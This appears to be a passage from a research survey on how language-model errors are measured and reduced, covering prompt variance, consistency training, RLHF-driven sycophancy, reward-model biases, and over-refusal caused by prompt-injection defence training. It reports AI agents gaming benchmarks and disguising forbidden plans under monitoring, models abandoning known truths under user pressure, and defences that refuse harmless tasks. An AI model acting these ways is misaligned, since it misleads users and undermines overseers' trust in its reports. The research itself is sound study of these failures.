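A user can ask the same question in several ways and take the most common answer. If a model is right 80% of the time with each of three wordings and its errors are independent, the majority answer is right 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of the time. If it gets the same questions wrong with every wording, the majority answer is still right only 80% of the time, even though the user has run three times as many prompts. Repeating one prompt can help even less. Ku found no meaningful gain from a vote among five answers, and a vote cannot correct the answers to questions in Humanity's First Exam that a model failed six times out of six.

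Developers also normally need ten times as many queries to test a model on ten formats instead of one. Sclar and colleagues reduced the number of queries with an algorithm that tries each format on a few examples, then spends most of the remaining queries on the formats likely to be the best or the worst. Testing GPT-3.5 with 320 formats cost less than $10 per task.

The wordings also have to set the same task. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tests models with five versions of each prompt, but for reasoning questions one version includes an instruction to think step by step. A higher score with that version may come from the extra reasoning rather than the wording.

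Choosing one good wording in advance would take fewer resources, but there may be no simple rule for doing so. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) analysed 50 prompts that ask models to grade other models' answers. Features such as length, sentence structure, choice of verb and the role given to the model predicted agreement between models no better than chance. With only 50 prompts, the analysis could have missed modest effects.

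### Training for consistency

Consistency training changes the model so that it responds in the same way to different versions of a prompt. In general form, it minimises the average of

d(f(x, version 1), f(x, version 2))

where f is the model's output or internal activity for question x, and d measures the difference between the two. The right answer does not appear in this formula. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with two wordings and gives the same wrong answer with three others. Training it to match its most common answer would make it perfectly consistent and always wrong.

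*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, a study from June 2026, tested seven such methods on models with deliberately introduced faults. One fault was the shortcut from the first section, in which models learned from filtered restaurant reviews that "ambiance" meant a high score. Consistency training weakened the shortcut in only about half of 173 runs, as expected by chance if it had no effect. A model that responds to "ambiance" the same way in every version of a prompt is already consistent, so this training has little to correct.

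Two of the methods compared prompts with and without a misleading cue. Matching the model's outputs reduced its use of the shortcut by 13.2 percentage points on average, while matching its internal activations increased it by 9.5 points. Neither result was statistically significant, with 20 runs of each method.

Consistency training had clearer effects on other faults. Among models that had learned to cheat on tests, cheating fell in 63% of 175 runs. Among models that had learned to confirm users' wrong sums, the fault became less common in only 25% of 174 runs. The researchers suggest that consistency training suppresses varied, unstable behaviour and strengthens behaviour that is already stable. But simply training models on their own answers, without selecting for consistency, also reduced cheating, so selecting for consistency may have contributed little to the drop. The simpler training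 did not make models agree with wrong users more often.

Earlier research had found that consistency training reduced such agreement. The models in that research usually answered correctly when the prompt contained no misleading cue, so the training extended correct answers, rather than wrong ones, to prompts with a cue. This suggests that developers should correct a known fault before training for consistency, as the 2026 study recommends.

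The two methods that compare prompts may also have damaged the models' general knowledge. On a multiple-choice test where guessing gives 25%, models averaged 26% and 28% after these methods and about 52% after the others. However, the paper's averages by method do not match its averages by model, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

### Instructions to avoid a bias

Telling a model to ignore the order of the options, or some other irrelevant feature, takes almost no effort. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested such instructions on GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. Without them, the models chose the first option in opinion questions 77% to 79% of the time, compared with 36.8% expected by chance. In comparisons of two items, the order changed the choice in 30% to 66% of cases.

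| Kind of bias | Example | Change with debiasing instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Response | Choosing the first option in a survey | +40.5 (position independence) |
| Social | Filling a gap in a story with a stereotype | +5.9 (accuracy) |
| Information processing | Preferring whichever product comes first | −1.1 (accuracy) |
| Judgement | Estimating too high after seeing an irrelevant high number | −4.4 (accuracy) |

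The large gain for response bias should be treated with some caution. The score for position independence is 1 − 2 × |p − 0.5|, where p is how often the model chooses the first option. A model that chooses the first option half the time scores a perfect 1, while one that chooses it at the chance rate of 36.8% scores only 0.74. A model can therefore get the top score while still favouring the first option. The gain also seems to be measured against prompts that encouraged the bias, so the gain over an ordinary prompt may be smaller.

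For judgement biases, an answer counts as accurate if it matches the one the model gives without the misleading information. An instruction can also lower this score by changing the model's answers for an unrelated reason, so the 4.4-point loss does not necessarily mean that the misleading number had more influence. Still, the instruction did not bring the answers closer to those the model gave without the number.

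Huang and colleagues also tried subtracting a "bias direction" from the activations of the two open models, a method similar to those Chand and colleagues tested for reducing stereotypes. This reduced the share of biased responses by 26% to 32%. Llama's scores on 25 other benchmarks hardly changed, but correcting judgement biases lowered Qwen's scores by up to 19 points.

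## From 2022: errors learned from human approval

Researchers deliberately trained the models in the previous section to confirm users' wrong sums. Chatbots can pick up the same habit from the ordinary training that makes them helpful, because that training rewards answers people like.

### From comparisons to scores

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company turns a pretrained model into a chatbot. Developers first fine-tune it on good answers written by people or by other models. Reinforcement learning follows: the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scores often come from a reward model, which learns from human preferences:

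1. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one.
2. The reward model learns to give each answer a score r, so that the difference between two scores predicts the raters' choice. The usual formula, named after Bradley and Terry, is

   P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

3. The chatbot trains to write answers with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

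If raters choose A over B 60% of the time, the formula puts A's score ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 above B's. The reward model learns which answer people chose but not why. If they tend to choose longer answers, or answers that agree with the user, those features become associated with higher scores whether or not they make an answer better. When they don't, the association is a spurious correlation in the comparisons, and a reward model that relies on it has learned a shortcut.

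### How training amplifies a preference

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what happens next. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) If training works perfectly, the new probability of an answer y is proportional to

p_old(y) × e^(β × r(y))

where β is the strength of the training. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the original model agrees 30% of the time and corrects the user 70% of the time. Raters slightly prefer agreement, by 60% to 40%, so the agreeing answer scores 0.41 higher. Each unit of β then multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5. The model agrees 39% of the time at β = 1, 76% at β = 5 and 96% at β = 10. A mild preference among raters has become a near-certainty in the model.

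Light and heavy training can change the share of agreeing answers in opposite directions. Suppose every correction scores 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth, which is especially charming, scores 3. Agreeing answers average 0.3, less than corrections do, and light training (β = 0.5) reduces their share from 30% to 26%. Heavy training (β = 2) favors the few charming answers so strongly that the share rises to 71%.

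Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or objected to the model's reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with the reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on 30% to 40% of prompts. When the researchers had a model write several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, the model became more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others. This suggests that preference training also teaches models to correct users, though not on every question.

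Their proposed fix subtracts a penalty λ from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. In the 60% to 40% example, λ = 0.41 cancels the raters' preference, and the model goes back to agreeing 30% of the time. The method can't lower agreement below that rate, because it only stops training from adding sycophancy. The penalty also requires a program that can detect both when an answer agrees with the user and when the user is wrong. A penalty on all agreement would teach the model to contradict users who are right. Shapira and colleagues did not test the fix, but they cite a 2024 study by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty made models less sycophantic.

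### Flattery reaches the public

Researchers suspected early on that human preferences contributed to sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) tested chatbots with hints such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". They also analysed human comparisons of answers and found that people were more likely to prefer those matching the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. They concluded that sycophancy was a "general behavior of AI assistants" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

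Many users saw the problem in April 2025. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on April 25, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company changed the model's standing instructions two days later and began restoring the previous version on April 28.

The update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Suppose, for example, that the main signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, and user feedback scores the flattering answer 2 points above the honest one. If the main signal has a weight of 0.8 and user feedback 0.2, the honest answer wins by 0.4 points. If the weights change to 0.6 and 0.4, it loses by 0.2 points.

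OpenAI's checks before the release did not include a test for sycophancy. The update did well on the usual automatic tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Their approval could hardly have revealed the problem, since sycophantic answers tend to please users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway.

### Approval of what users have done

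Sycophancy is harder to measure when a user asks for personal advice and there is no correct answer to check. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama, on three kinds of message:

- On 3,027 requests for advice, people endorsed the user's actions in 39% of cases. The models' rate was on average 48 points higher.
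- On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum, readers had voted that the writer was in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.
- On 6,560 statements about harmful, dishonest or illegal acts, the models endorsed the act in 47% of cases.

The paper's headline claim is that AI affirms users "49% more often" than people do. This figure appears to be the average of the three numbers, so it would be a difference in percentage points rather than a relative increase of about half. The rates for advice and harmful acts leave out replies that took no side. For a typical model, only 885 of the 3,027 replies to requests for advice took a side. Every Reddit writer in the test was in the wrong, so a model that judged at random would also have sided with about half of them. The comparison with people on ordinary advice is therefore stronger evidence of sycophancy than the Reddit result.

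In three experiments with 2,405 people, Cheng and colleagues measured the effects of sycophantic replies. Some participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read a reply, while others discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. Those who got sycophantic replies rated themselves 25% to 62% more "in the right" than those who got critical ones, and were 10% to 28% less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were smallest for the real conflicts. Neither a neutral tone nor the knowledge that an AI had written the reply made a significant difference. The experiments measured intentions, not whether anyone apologised. They also compared sycophantic replies with critical ones, so some of the gap may come from critical replies making people less sure of themselves.

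Participants preferred the replies that misled them. In a 2025 preprint covering two of the experiments, Cheng and colleagues reported that people rated sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality. A reward model trained on such ratings would learn to favour sycophantic replies.

### Arguments that go on for 25 turns

Most tests of sycophancy stop after one or two objections. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to play a user who is wrong, never gives in and raises a new argument each turn, for up to 25 turns. Half of the 200 opening questions assumed something false, such as that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors, and the other half assumed a stereotype. A conversation counted as a collapse when the tested model stated the false assumption as true in its own voice.

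| Model | False facts: wrong at turn 1 | Collapsed by turn 5 | Collapsed by turn 25 | Stereotypes: collapsed by turn 5 | Collapsed by turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8% | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3% | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2% | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | 37% | 57% | 90% | 17% | 44% |

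The collapse rate rose with conversation length for all seven models tested. It could not have fallen, because each conversation ended at its first collapse, so only the size of the rise is informative. A five-turn test would have missed more than half of GPT-5.6 Terra's collapses on false facts and all of them on stereotypes.

The rates include questions that a model got wrong from the start, which reflect ignorance rather than sycophancy. Excluding them makes little difference for the four commercial models. For OLMo, it leaves 63 false-fact questions, and the model collapsed on 53 of them (84%). A version of OLMo that reasons before answering did no better on false facts and worse on stereotypes, where it collapsed in 62% of conversations.

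In 50% to 89% of the collapses that Tang and colleagues analysed in models with visible reasoning, the reasoning still contained the correct position. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave in about the traffic lights at turn 12, even though it had reasoned that agreeing would be a lie. It had also planned to add a corrective note but left it out. More knowledge would not fix such a failure. Few real users would argue for 25 turns, so the rates measure how well models hold out, not how often they give in during ordinary use.

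### When changing an answer is right

Many studies report a flip rate, the share of answers a model changes after an objection. Some of these changes may be corrections, because an objection can prompt a model to find its own mistake. Suppose that, out of 100 answers, model A corrects 20 wrong ones and model B replaces 20 right ones with wrong ones. Both have a flip rate of 20%, but A's accuracy rises by 20 points and B's falls by 20.

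Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested 11 commercial models. On arithmetic problems, one model redid the calculation under pressure and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without showing any work. They also replayed each conversation with the user's objection deleted, to see how often the model would have changed its answer anyway. On some arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its answer without the objection about 26% of the time, which a simple flip rate would count as sycophancy.

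The wording of the objection affected which models looked worst. On moral questions, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38.1 percentage points more often when the user stated the opposite opinion than when there was no pressure. When the user mildly disputed the answer without giving an opinion, the increase was only 4.7 points. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 13.1 and 21.7. Across ten models, the ranking under stated opinions had almost no correlation with the ranking under disputes (−0.01). Pressure also changed models' answers far more on questions where those answers varied from one try to the next, so a test made of such questions would make any model look more sycophantic.

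A model's confidence can hide its sycophancy as well. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, separate how firmly a model holds an answer from how far a user's suggestion moves it:

gap = ln p(own answer) − ln p(suggested answer)

push = gap before the suggestion − gap after it

The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the first gap. Suppose one model assigns 90% probability to its own answer and 5% to the suggested one, a gap of 2.89, while another assigns them 50% and 30%, a gap of 0.51. The same push of 1.5 from the user changes the second model's answer but not the first's.

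### Where in training sycophancy arises

Models can be sycophantic before they have had any preference training, so human approval is not the only cause. Yao and colleagues tested 13 versions of open models, from the pretrained stage to the released chatbot. Every pretrained model leaned towards an answer that someone in the prompt had suggested, and a professor's suggestion moved it more than an unreliable person's. The difference makes sense for a model that predicts text, since experts in its training data are more often right. Pretrained models rarely gave up a stated answer when the user merely objected, but every version with later training did so more often.

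Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined 741 checkpoints (saved versions) from 30 lineages, or training paths from a pretrained model to a released one, in 10 model families. They got a partly different result. In most lineages, both behaviours were present before the later training, which then raised or lowered them. It changed how often a model gave up its answer when a user had the opposite opinion by a median of 11 percentage points. The results may differ because the two studies tested models in different situations. Yao and colleagues challenged models' own correct answers to factual questions. Huang and Cai mostly used moral questions and wrote the model's first answer for it, and a model may more easily give up an answer it would not have chosen.

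Some "pretraining" also includes chatbot-style text. In OLMo 3 7B, hearing the opposite opinion from a user at first added 0.24 to the probability that the model would change its answer, compared with a neutral reply. This effect grew to 0.59 soon after chatbot-style text entered the training data, long before any preference training. In Apertus 8B, the effect stayed low until fine-tuning on example conversations, which raised it from 0.10 to 0.27.

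Later training had more influence on which questions a model gave way on. Predicting those questions for Tülu 3 8B from its own checkpoint after preference training removed 85% of the remaining error. Predicting them from a sibling that started from the same pretrained model but had different later training removed only 19%. A developer who builds on someone else's pretrained model therefore cannot rely on tests of another chatbot built on the same model.

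These studies suggest that preference training amplifies or reshapes sycophancy more often than it creates it. Better human ratings would help, but would probably not remove the sycophancy that models learn by imitating text.

### Length and formatting

Raters often prefer answers that look thorough, and reward models often score such answers higher. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) gives the example of two explanations of why leaves change colour, a short, correct one and a long one with bold text and a made-up "autumn hormone". The reward model FsfairX scored the false explanation higher, at −3.0312 against −3.0468. By the Bradley–Terry formula, this difference means a preference of only 50.4%, but a system that always keeps the higher-scoring answer would keep the false one.

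The simplest correction for length subtracts a small amount from the score for every character in the answer. A more elaborate one estimates how scores rise with length and removes that trend. Shinoda and colleagues tried to correct for five features at once by changing the activity of neurons within the reward model: length, number of paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold text and words repeated from the question. They found the neurons whose activity rose or fell most closely with each feature, less than 2% of the total, and fixed each neuron's activity at its median.

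The table shows how often FsfairX chose the better of two answers on the RM-Bench benchmark. The better answer has the more elaborate style in the easy pairs and the plainer style in the hard pairs.

| Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Length penalty | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| Removing the length trend | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
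| Fixing neurons | 89.0% | 75.7% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

Removing the trend overcorrected and left the model biased towards plain answers. Fixing neurons avoided this side effect but did not improve accuracy on the hard pairs. With a smaller reward model, it raised that accuracy from 45.7% to 47.6%, compared with 51.3% for the length penalty. Shinoda and colleagues emphasise that their method has no trade-off, which is mostly true, but its benefits on these tests were also small.

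They also used the reward models to train chatbots. After training with the uncorrected FsfairX, Llama 3 8B wrote answers about 20% longer. With the length penalty, its answers became slightly shorter than before training, and with fixed neurons they stayed almost as long as with no correction. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the chatbot's answer to a reference answer 49.7% of the time with no correction, 46.9% with the penalty and 51.2% with fixed neurons. After an adjustment for length, the penalty did best, at 44.0%, compared with 37.8% for no correction and 39.5% for fixed neurons. Judges can also have a length bias, so the unadjusted win rates may understate the quality of the shorter answers.

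### Models that grade their own text

Developers increasingly use language models as graders because human ratings are slow and expensive. A grader may rate text higher when it resembles the grader's own. In the comparisons just described, GPT-4 Turbo judged each chatbot's answer against a reference answer that GPT-4 Turbo had also written. A bias toward its own text would lower every chatbot's win rate, and it would distort the ranking if some chatbots write more like GPT-4 Turbo than others. If developers then trained other models on the grader's choices, those models would learn its biases, as they would learn a human rater's.

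Claude Sonnet 5 was both the judge and one of the tested models in SPINE, and Tang and colleagues warn that this may have affected the results. A human annotator who had not seen the judge's verdicts agreed with 88 of a sample of 100. The judge was therefore fairly reliable overall, but it may still have been more lenient with its own replies. Testing this would require comparing its errors on its own replies with its errors on other models' replies, or having a second model grade the same conversations. Until someone does so, high scores from a related grader are weak evidence.

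### Refusing harmless requests

Developers also train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, and this can make them refuse harmless ones. A model that has learned to associate the word "kill" with danger might refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program. Even a low error rate can produce many mistaken refusals, because most requests are harmless. If 100 of 100,000 requests are dangerous, a model that refuses 99% of those and 1% of the rest will refuse 99 dangerous requests and 999 harmless ones.

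For agents, which use tools such as email or a file system to carry out tasks in several steps, the side effects can go beyond a single refusal. An email or web page that an agent reads may contain malicious instructions, so developers train some models to ignore them. StruQ trains a model to treat marked-off text as data, SecAlign uses preference training, and Meta SecAlign is Meta's version of SecAlign. In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao measured in March 2026 how this training affected ordinary work. They gave small models 97 harmless tasks of up to ten steps each and added suspicious-sounding phrases to some tool outputs.

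| Model | Defence | Valid first step | Refused | Unusable output | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 96.9% | 1.0% | 2.1% | 86.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | StruQ | 22.7% | 8.2% | 69.1% | 80.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | SecAlign | 52.6% | 47.4% | 0.0% | 63.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta SecAlign | 94.8% | 0.0% | 5.2% | 85.6% |
| Mistral 7B | None | 97.9% | 0.0% | 2.1% | 50.5% |
| Mistral 7B | StruQ | 23.7% | 5.2% | 71.1% | 14.4% |
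| Mistral 7B | SecAlign | 53.6% | 46.4% | 0.0% | 1.0% |

The agent took its first step before reading any outside text, so suspicious tool output could not have caused those failures. Llama with StruQ failed its first step on most tasks but still completed four-fifths of them by trying again, whereas Mistral with SecAlign usually kept failing until it ran out of steps.

Meta SecAlign's agent did almost as well as an undefended one, so defence training does not inevitably cause the damage. The comparison is imprecise, however, because Meta SecAlign runs on Llama 3.1 and the undefended agent in the table runs on Llama 3.

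Li and Zhao think the models learned shortcuts, reacting to words and formats instead of recognising malicious instructions. Their second test, on 61 harmless technical texts with phrases such as "override timeout settings", supports this for refusals. The undefended Llama refused none, while the StruQ version refused 70.5% and the SecAlign version 24.6%. Toxicity classifiers made the same kind of mistake with dialect and identity words. Shortcuts explain StruQ's unusable output less well, since many of those failures were in the format of the action and happened before any suspicious text appeared. These failures look more like catastrophic forgetting, though Li and Zhao did not test for it.

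### AI agents that search for fixes

Developers could look for fixes with fewer side effects by testing many more candidates. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents do this for ten failures, including sycophancy, hallucination, social bias and overconfidence. For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried them on an open model with two to seven billion parameters, and shared the results. Each attempt took about 30 minutes of training, and a search lasted up to 48 hours.

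On each of three to five benchmarks, a method's score was the share of the possible improvement it achieved:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

An increase from 60% to 90% counts as 0.75. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these values, which made it hard to succeed by exploiting one test. The geometric mean is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so a method with 0.8 on two benchmarks and 0 on a third would score 0, although its ordinary average is 0.53.

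The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large, and reduced nearly all the failures in simulated conversations. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents achieved 85% of the possible improvement, compared with 20% for the best idea from human researchers. The 28 researchers had up to eight hours each but could not test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct contest.

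To catch side effects, they rejected any method that clearly lowered the model's scores in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions, meaning that the 95% confidence interval for the new score lay entirely below the one for the old score. If each interval extended 3 points in either direction, a 5-point loss would still pass. The main experiments also treated each failure separately, so a fix for sycophancy could have made another failure worse without lowering the agents' scores. They left many other abilities unmeasured and did not check whether the improvements would survive further training.

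In a later experiment with stricter checks, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the larger Claude Opus 4.8. Chen and colleagues rejected any attempt that significantly worsened one of the ten failures or made the model refuse more harmless requests. After about 60 hours, the best attempt, which used only about 2,400 examples, scored 65% on simulated conversations, compared with 72% for the released model. Those conversations covered only the ten failures, so the result does not mean that so little data could replace the rest of the released model's safety training.

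The agents sometimes cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. In others, it imitated the format of a benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the 39 became a reported method. Such monitoring is easier when a benchmark defines success. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated research could produce badly misleading safety assessments even if the agents are not trying to deceive anyone. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to problems where people must judge the work themselves.

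## From 2023: checking whether reported errors persist in newer models

Developers update and replace chatbots so often that a published report of an error may describe a model nobody uses any more. An update can also bring new errors to a model that keeps its name. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compares the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same tasks. One task had 500 questions that asked the model to reason step by step about whether a number is prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. The average length of GPT-4's answers fell from 821 characters to 4. Asked whether 17077 is prime, the March version of GPT-4 listed the steps for finding a divisor and correctly concluded that it is, while the June version wrote only "No".

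### A changed habit or a lost ability

Chen and colleagues' test contained only primes. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2023) also tested the models on 500 composite numbers. The March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime", and the June version almost always answered "composite". GPT-3.5 had switched from "composite" to "prime". A model that always answers "prime" scores 100% on a test of primes and 50% on a test with equal numbers of primes and composites. If an update makes it always answer "composite", its score falls to 0% on the first test but stays at 50% on the second. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that all four versions were equally bad at the task and that the original study contained no evidence of lost ability. Chen and colleagues added composite numbers in a revised version of their paper that August.

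The study's results for programming have a similar explanation. GPT-4 solved 52% of 50 easy problems in March and 10% in June, according to a website that runs the code. The June version had started to put quotation marks and the word "python" around its code, which stopped it from running. Without these additions, about 70% of its solutions worked, so its programming had probably improved. But the prompt had asked for "the code only", and any software that ran GPT-4's answers directly would have broken. Such a change in formatting can do as much damage as a lost ability, although it is easier to repair. Narayanan and Kapoor note that slightly different prompts could bring out the same abilities as before.

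Other changes look like side effects of a fix. GPT-4 directly answered 21% of 100 inappropriate questions in March and 5% in June. The rate also fell, from 78% to 31%, when the questions were combined with a well-known prompt for getting around its safety training. Its refusals became much shorter and often no longer gave a reason.

Users of later models have also suspected unannounced changes, which are hard to confirm. *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found* (NinjaHawk, 2026) describes a daily test of Claude Opus 5.5. The model always passed or always failed about 97% of 2,336 candidate questions, so the test used 78 that it answered correctly only some of the time. Accuracy was 58.4%, 59.2% and 57.1% in three successive ten-day periods. The test could reliably detect only changes of about 6.6 points or more, so a smaller decline is possible. In a separate trial, setting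 the model to low reasoning effort cut its output by 62% but its accuracy by only 8.3 points, with a standard error of 4.5. Answer length may therefore reveal some changes before accuracy does.

### Errors that grew with model size

Larger models usually make fewer errors. In 2022 researchers ran a contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, to find tasks on which they did worse than smaller ones. In one of the 11 winning tasks, the model was told to redefine π as 462 and then asked for its first digit. Larger models were more likely to ignore the instruction and answer 3. In another, "not" was added to multiple-choice questions, and larger models more often answered as if the word were absent.

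Some of these trends reversed. Jason Wei and colleagues at Google tested the 11 tasks on models with up to 540 billion parameters, trained with five times as much computation as those in the contest. Performance still fell with size on only four tasks. On six it fell and then rose, and on one it rose throughout.

A task can produce this U-shape if it contains an easier task that leads to the wrong answer. Take questions with two options and a "not". Let k be the probability that a model knows the fact and n the probability that it takes account of the "not". If it guesses whenever it does not know the fact, then

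accuracy = k × n + (1 − k) × ½

| Model | k | n | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.2 | 0 | 40% |
| Medium | 0.8 | 0.1 | 18% |
| Large | 0.95 | 0.95 | 93% |

The medium model does worse than the small one because it has learned more facts but still fails to account for most negations. Extrapolating from these two models would wrongly predict that the large one does even worse.

### Fifty findings, tested again

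The largest check of old findings so far is by Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, published in November 2026. Zou had also worked on the 2023 study of GPT-4. They took 50 widely cited findings about language models and repeated each experiment on 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend line to the size of the effect by model release date. They then calculated the relative effect size:

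e = fitted effect on 30 September 2026 / effect in the original paper

An e of 1 means the effect is as strong as the paper reported, and 0 means it is gone. A finding has expired if e is 0.2 or less.

Suppose a paper from January 2025 reported that models abandon 40% of their correct answers when a user objects. The trend line falls one point a month, from 30% for models released in July 2024 to 4% for those released in September 2026. Then e = 4/40 = 0.1, which is below the cut-off of one fifth, so the finding has expired. The line reached a fifth of the reported rate, or 8%, in May 2026, 16 months after the paper appeared, so the finding lasted 16 months.

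| Verdict | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 (44%) | Miscounting letters; errors in arithmetic in other number bases; missing facts in the middle of long texts; inventing references; abandoning correct answers when challenged; leaking private details from meeting summaries; declining more questions in Arabic than in English; preferring abstracts written by AI |
| Weakened | 17 (34%) | Knowing that A is B but not that B is A; failing questions that combine two facts; losing track of instructions over several turns; some social biases; preferring long answers when grading; inventing names of software packages; hallucinating in niche subjects; giving in to jailbreaks and to malicious instructions in documents |
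| Persists | 8 (16%) | Mostly preferences and judgements |
| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | Favouring one's own text when grading; praise that follows the user's preference; choosing "random" numbers unevenly |

According to Vladimir Gubailovsky's report on the study for the Russian magazine *TechInsider* (2026), expired findings lasted about 16 months on average. The finding that models reason for too long about simple arithmetic expired fastest, after about six weeks. A stereotyped description of Black women as "resilient" lasted more than three years.

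Six of the 11 findings on sycophancy and deception expired, compared with 16 of the other 39. With so few findings, the difference could easily be due to chance. Within this topic, models became less likely to give up a correct answer when challenged, but more likely to match their praise to what the user likes. One possible reason is that developers can train and test models on questions with known answers, but there is no known answer for how much praise a poem or a plan deserves.

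### Limits of the study

A finding has "expired" when the original experiment no longer produces much of the original effect in the average model. In the example, the 4% could come from ten new models that each abandon 4% of their correct answers, or from nine that abandon none and one that abandons 40%. The finding would count as expired in both cases, even though the model that abandons 40% is as bad as those in the original paper. Queen and Zou acknowledge that an effect can remain strong in individual models after a finding expires. An effect can also reverse. The trend line for abstracts now shows a preference against AI-written ones, which is still a bias.

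The 50 findings are not a random sample of known errors. Developers have probably heard of widely cited failures and may have worked on them first, so obscure ones could last longer. Papers also tend to become famous for large effects, some of which are partly due to luck and would shrink if the study were repeated. Queen and Zou ran reproduction checks, which should reduce this problem.

Contamination is another weakness, because the experiments reuse published prompts. A model that has often read how many Rs there are in "strawberry" can answer without counting. The results also depend on the test used. The finding that models give up correct answers when challenged has expired, yet GPT-5.6 Terra still gave in on most false facts in the 25-turn arguments described in the previous section.

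The trend lines also combine small and large models. Suppose that in every year, small models make an error 30% of the time and large ones 10%. If three of the four oldest models are small and three of the four newest are large, the average falls from 25% to 15% even though neither size has improved. Separate trends for small and large models would avoid this.

### A weakness that barely changed

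Newer models may fix well-known errors without improving at a particular task. In *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?*, Mäntylä (2026) repeated a test in which models decide which papers belong in a review of the research on a topic. The models were scored by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect decisions and about 0 for chance. Seven older models had averaged 0.347, and eight new ones averaged 0.365. A model that finds 70 of 100 relevant papers but also keeps 170 of 900 irrelevant ones scores about 0.36.

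The models mostly agreed with one another, so taking a vote among them would probably not help much. Clearer criteria for choosing papers helped only slightly. The scores varied more between reviews than between models, which suggests that much of the difficulty comes from the reviews. Some of the human decisions used as the right answers may also be inconsistent, in which case better models could not score much higher.

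Results on old models can still be useful. *Comparing performance of LLMs is not very interesting* (2026) argues that a failure shared by several obsolete models deserves attention because it may point to a basic limitation of the technology. Rerunning the test on newer models can help show whether it does.

### How old the tested models are

Many evaluations are out of date when they appear. *When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) examined 1,845 publications from 2023 to November 2026 that compared or tested language models. The median age of the newest model in each publication was 474 days at publication. The median was 218 days for preprints, which researchers post before peer review, and 504.5 days for journal articles. Of the 2026 publications whose newest model had an identifiable successor, 97% appeared after the successor's release.

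Slow journals cause only part of the delay. Where the dates were available, the newest model was a median of 299 days old when the journal received the article, and publication took a median of another 137 days. The sample leans towards medicine and does not cover all research. Gabashvili also cites a separate count of 5,343 medical papers, which found a similar median delay of 14.2 months.

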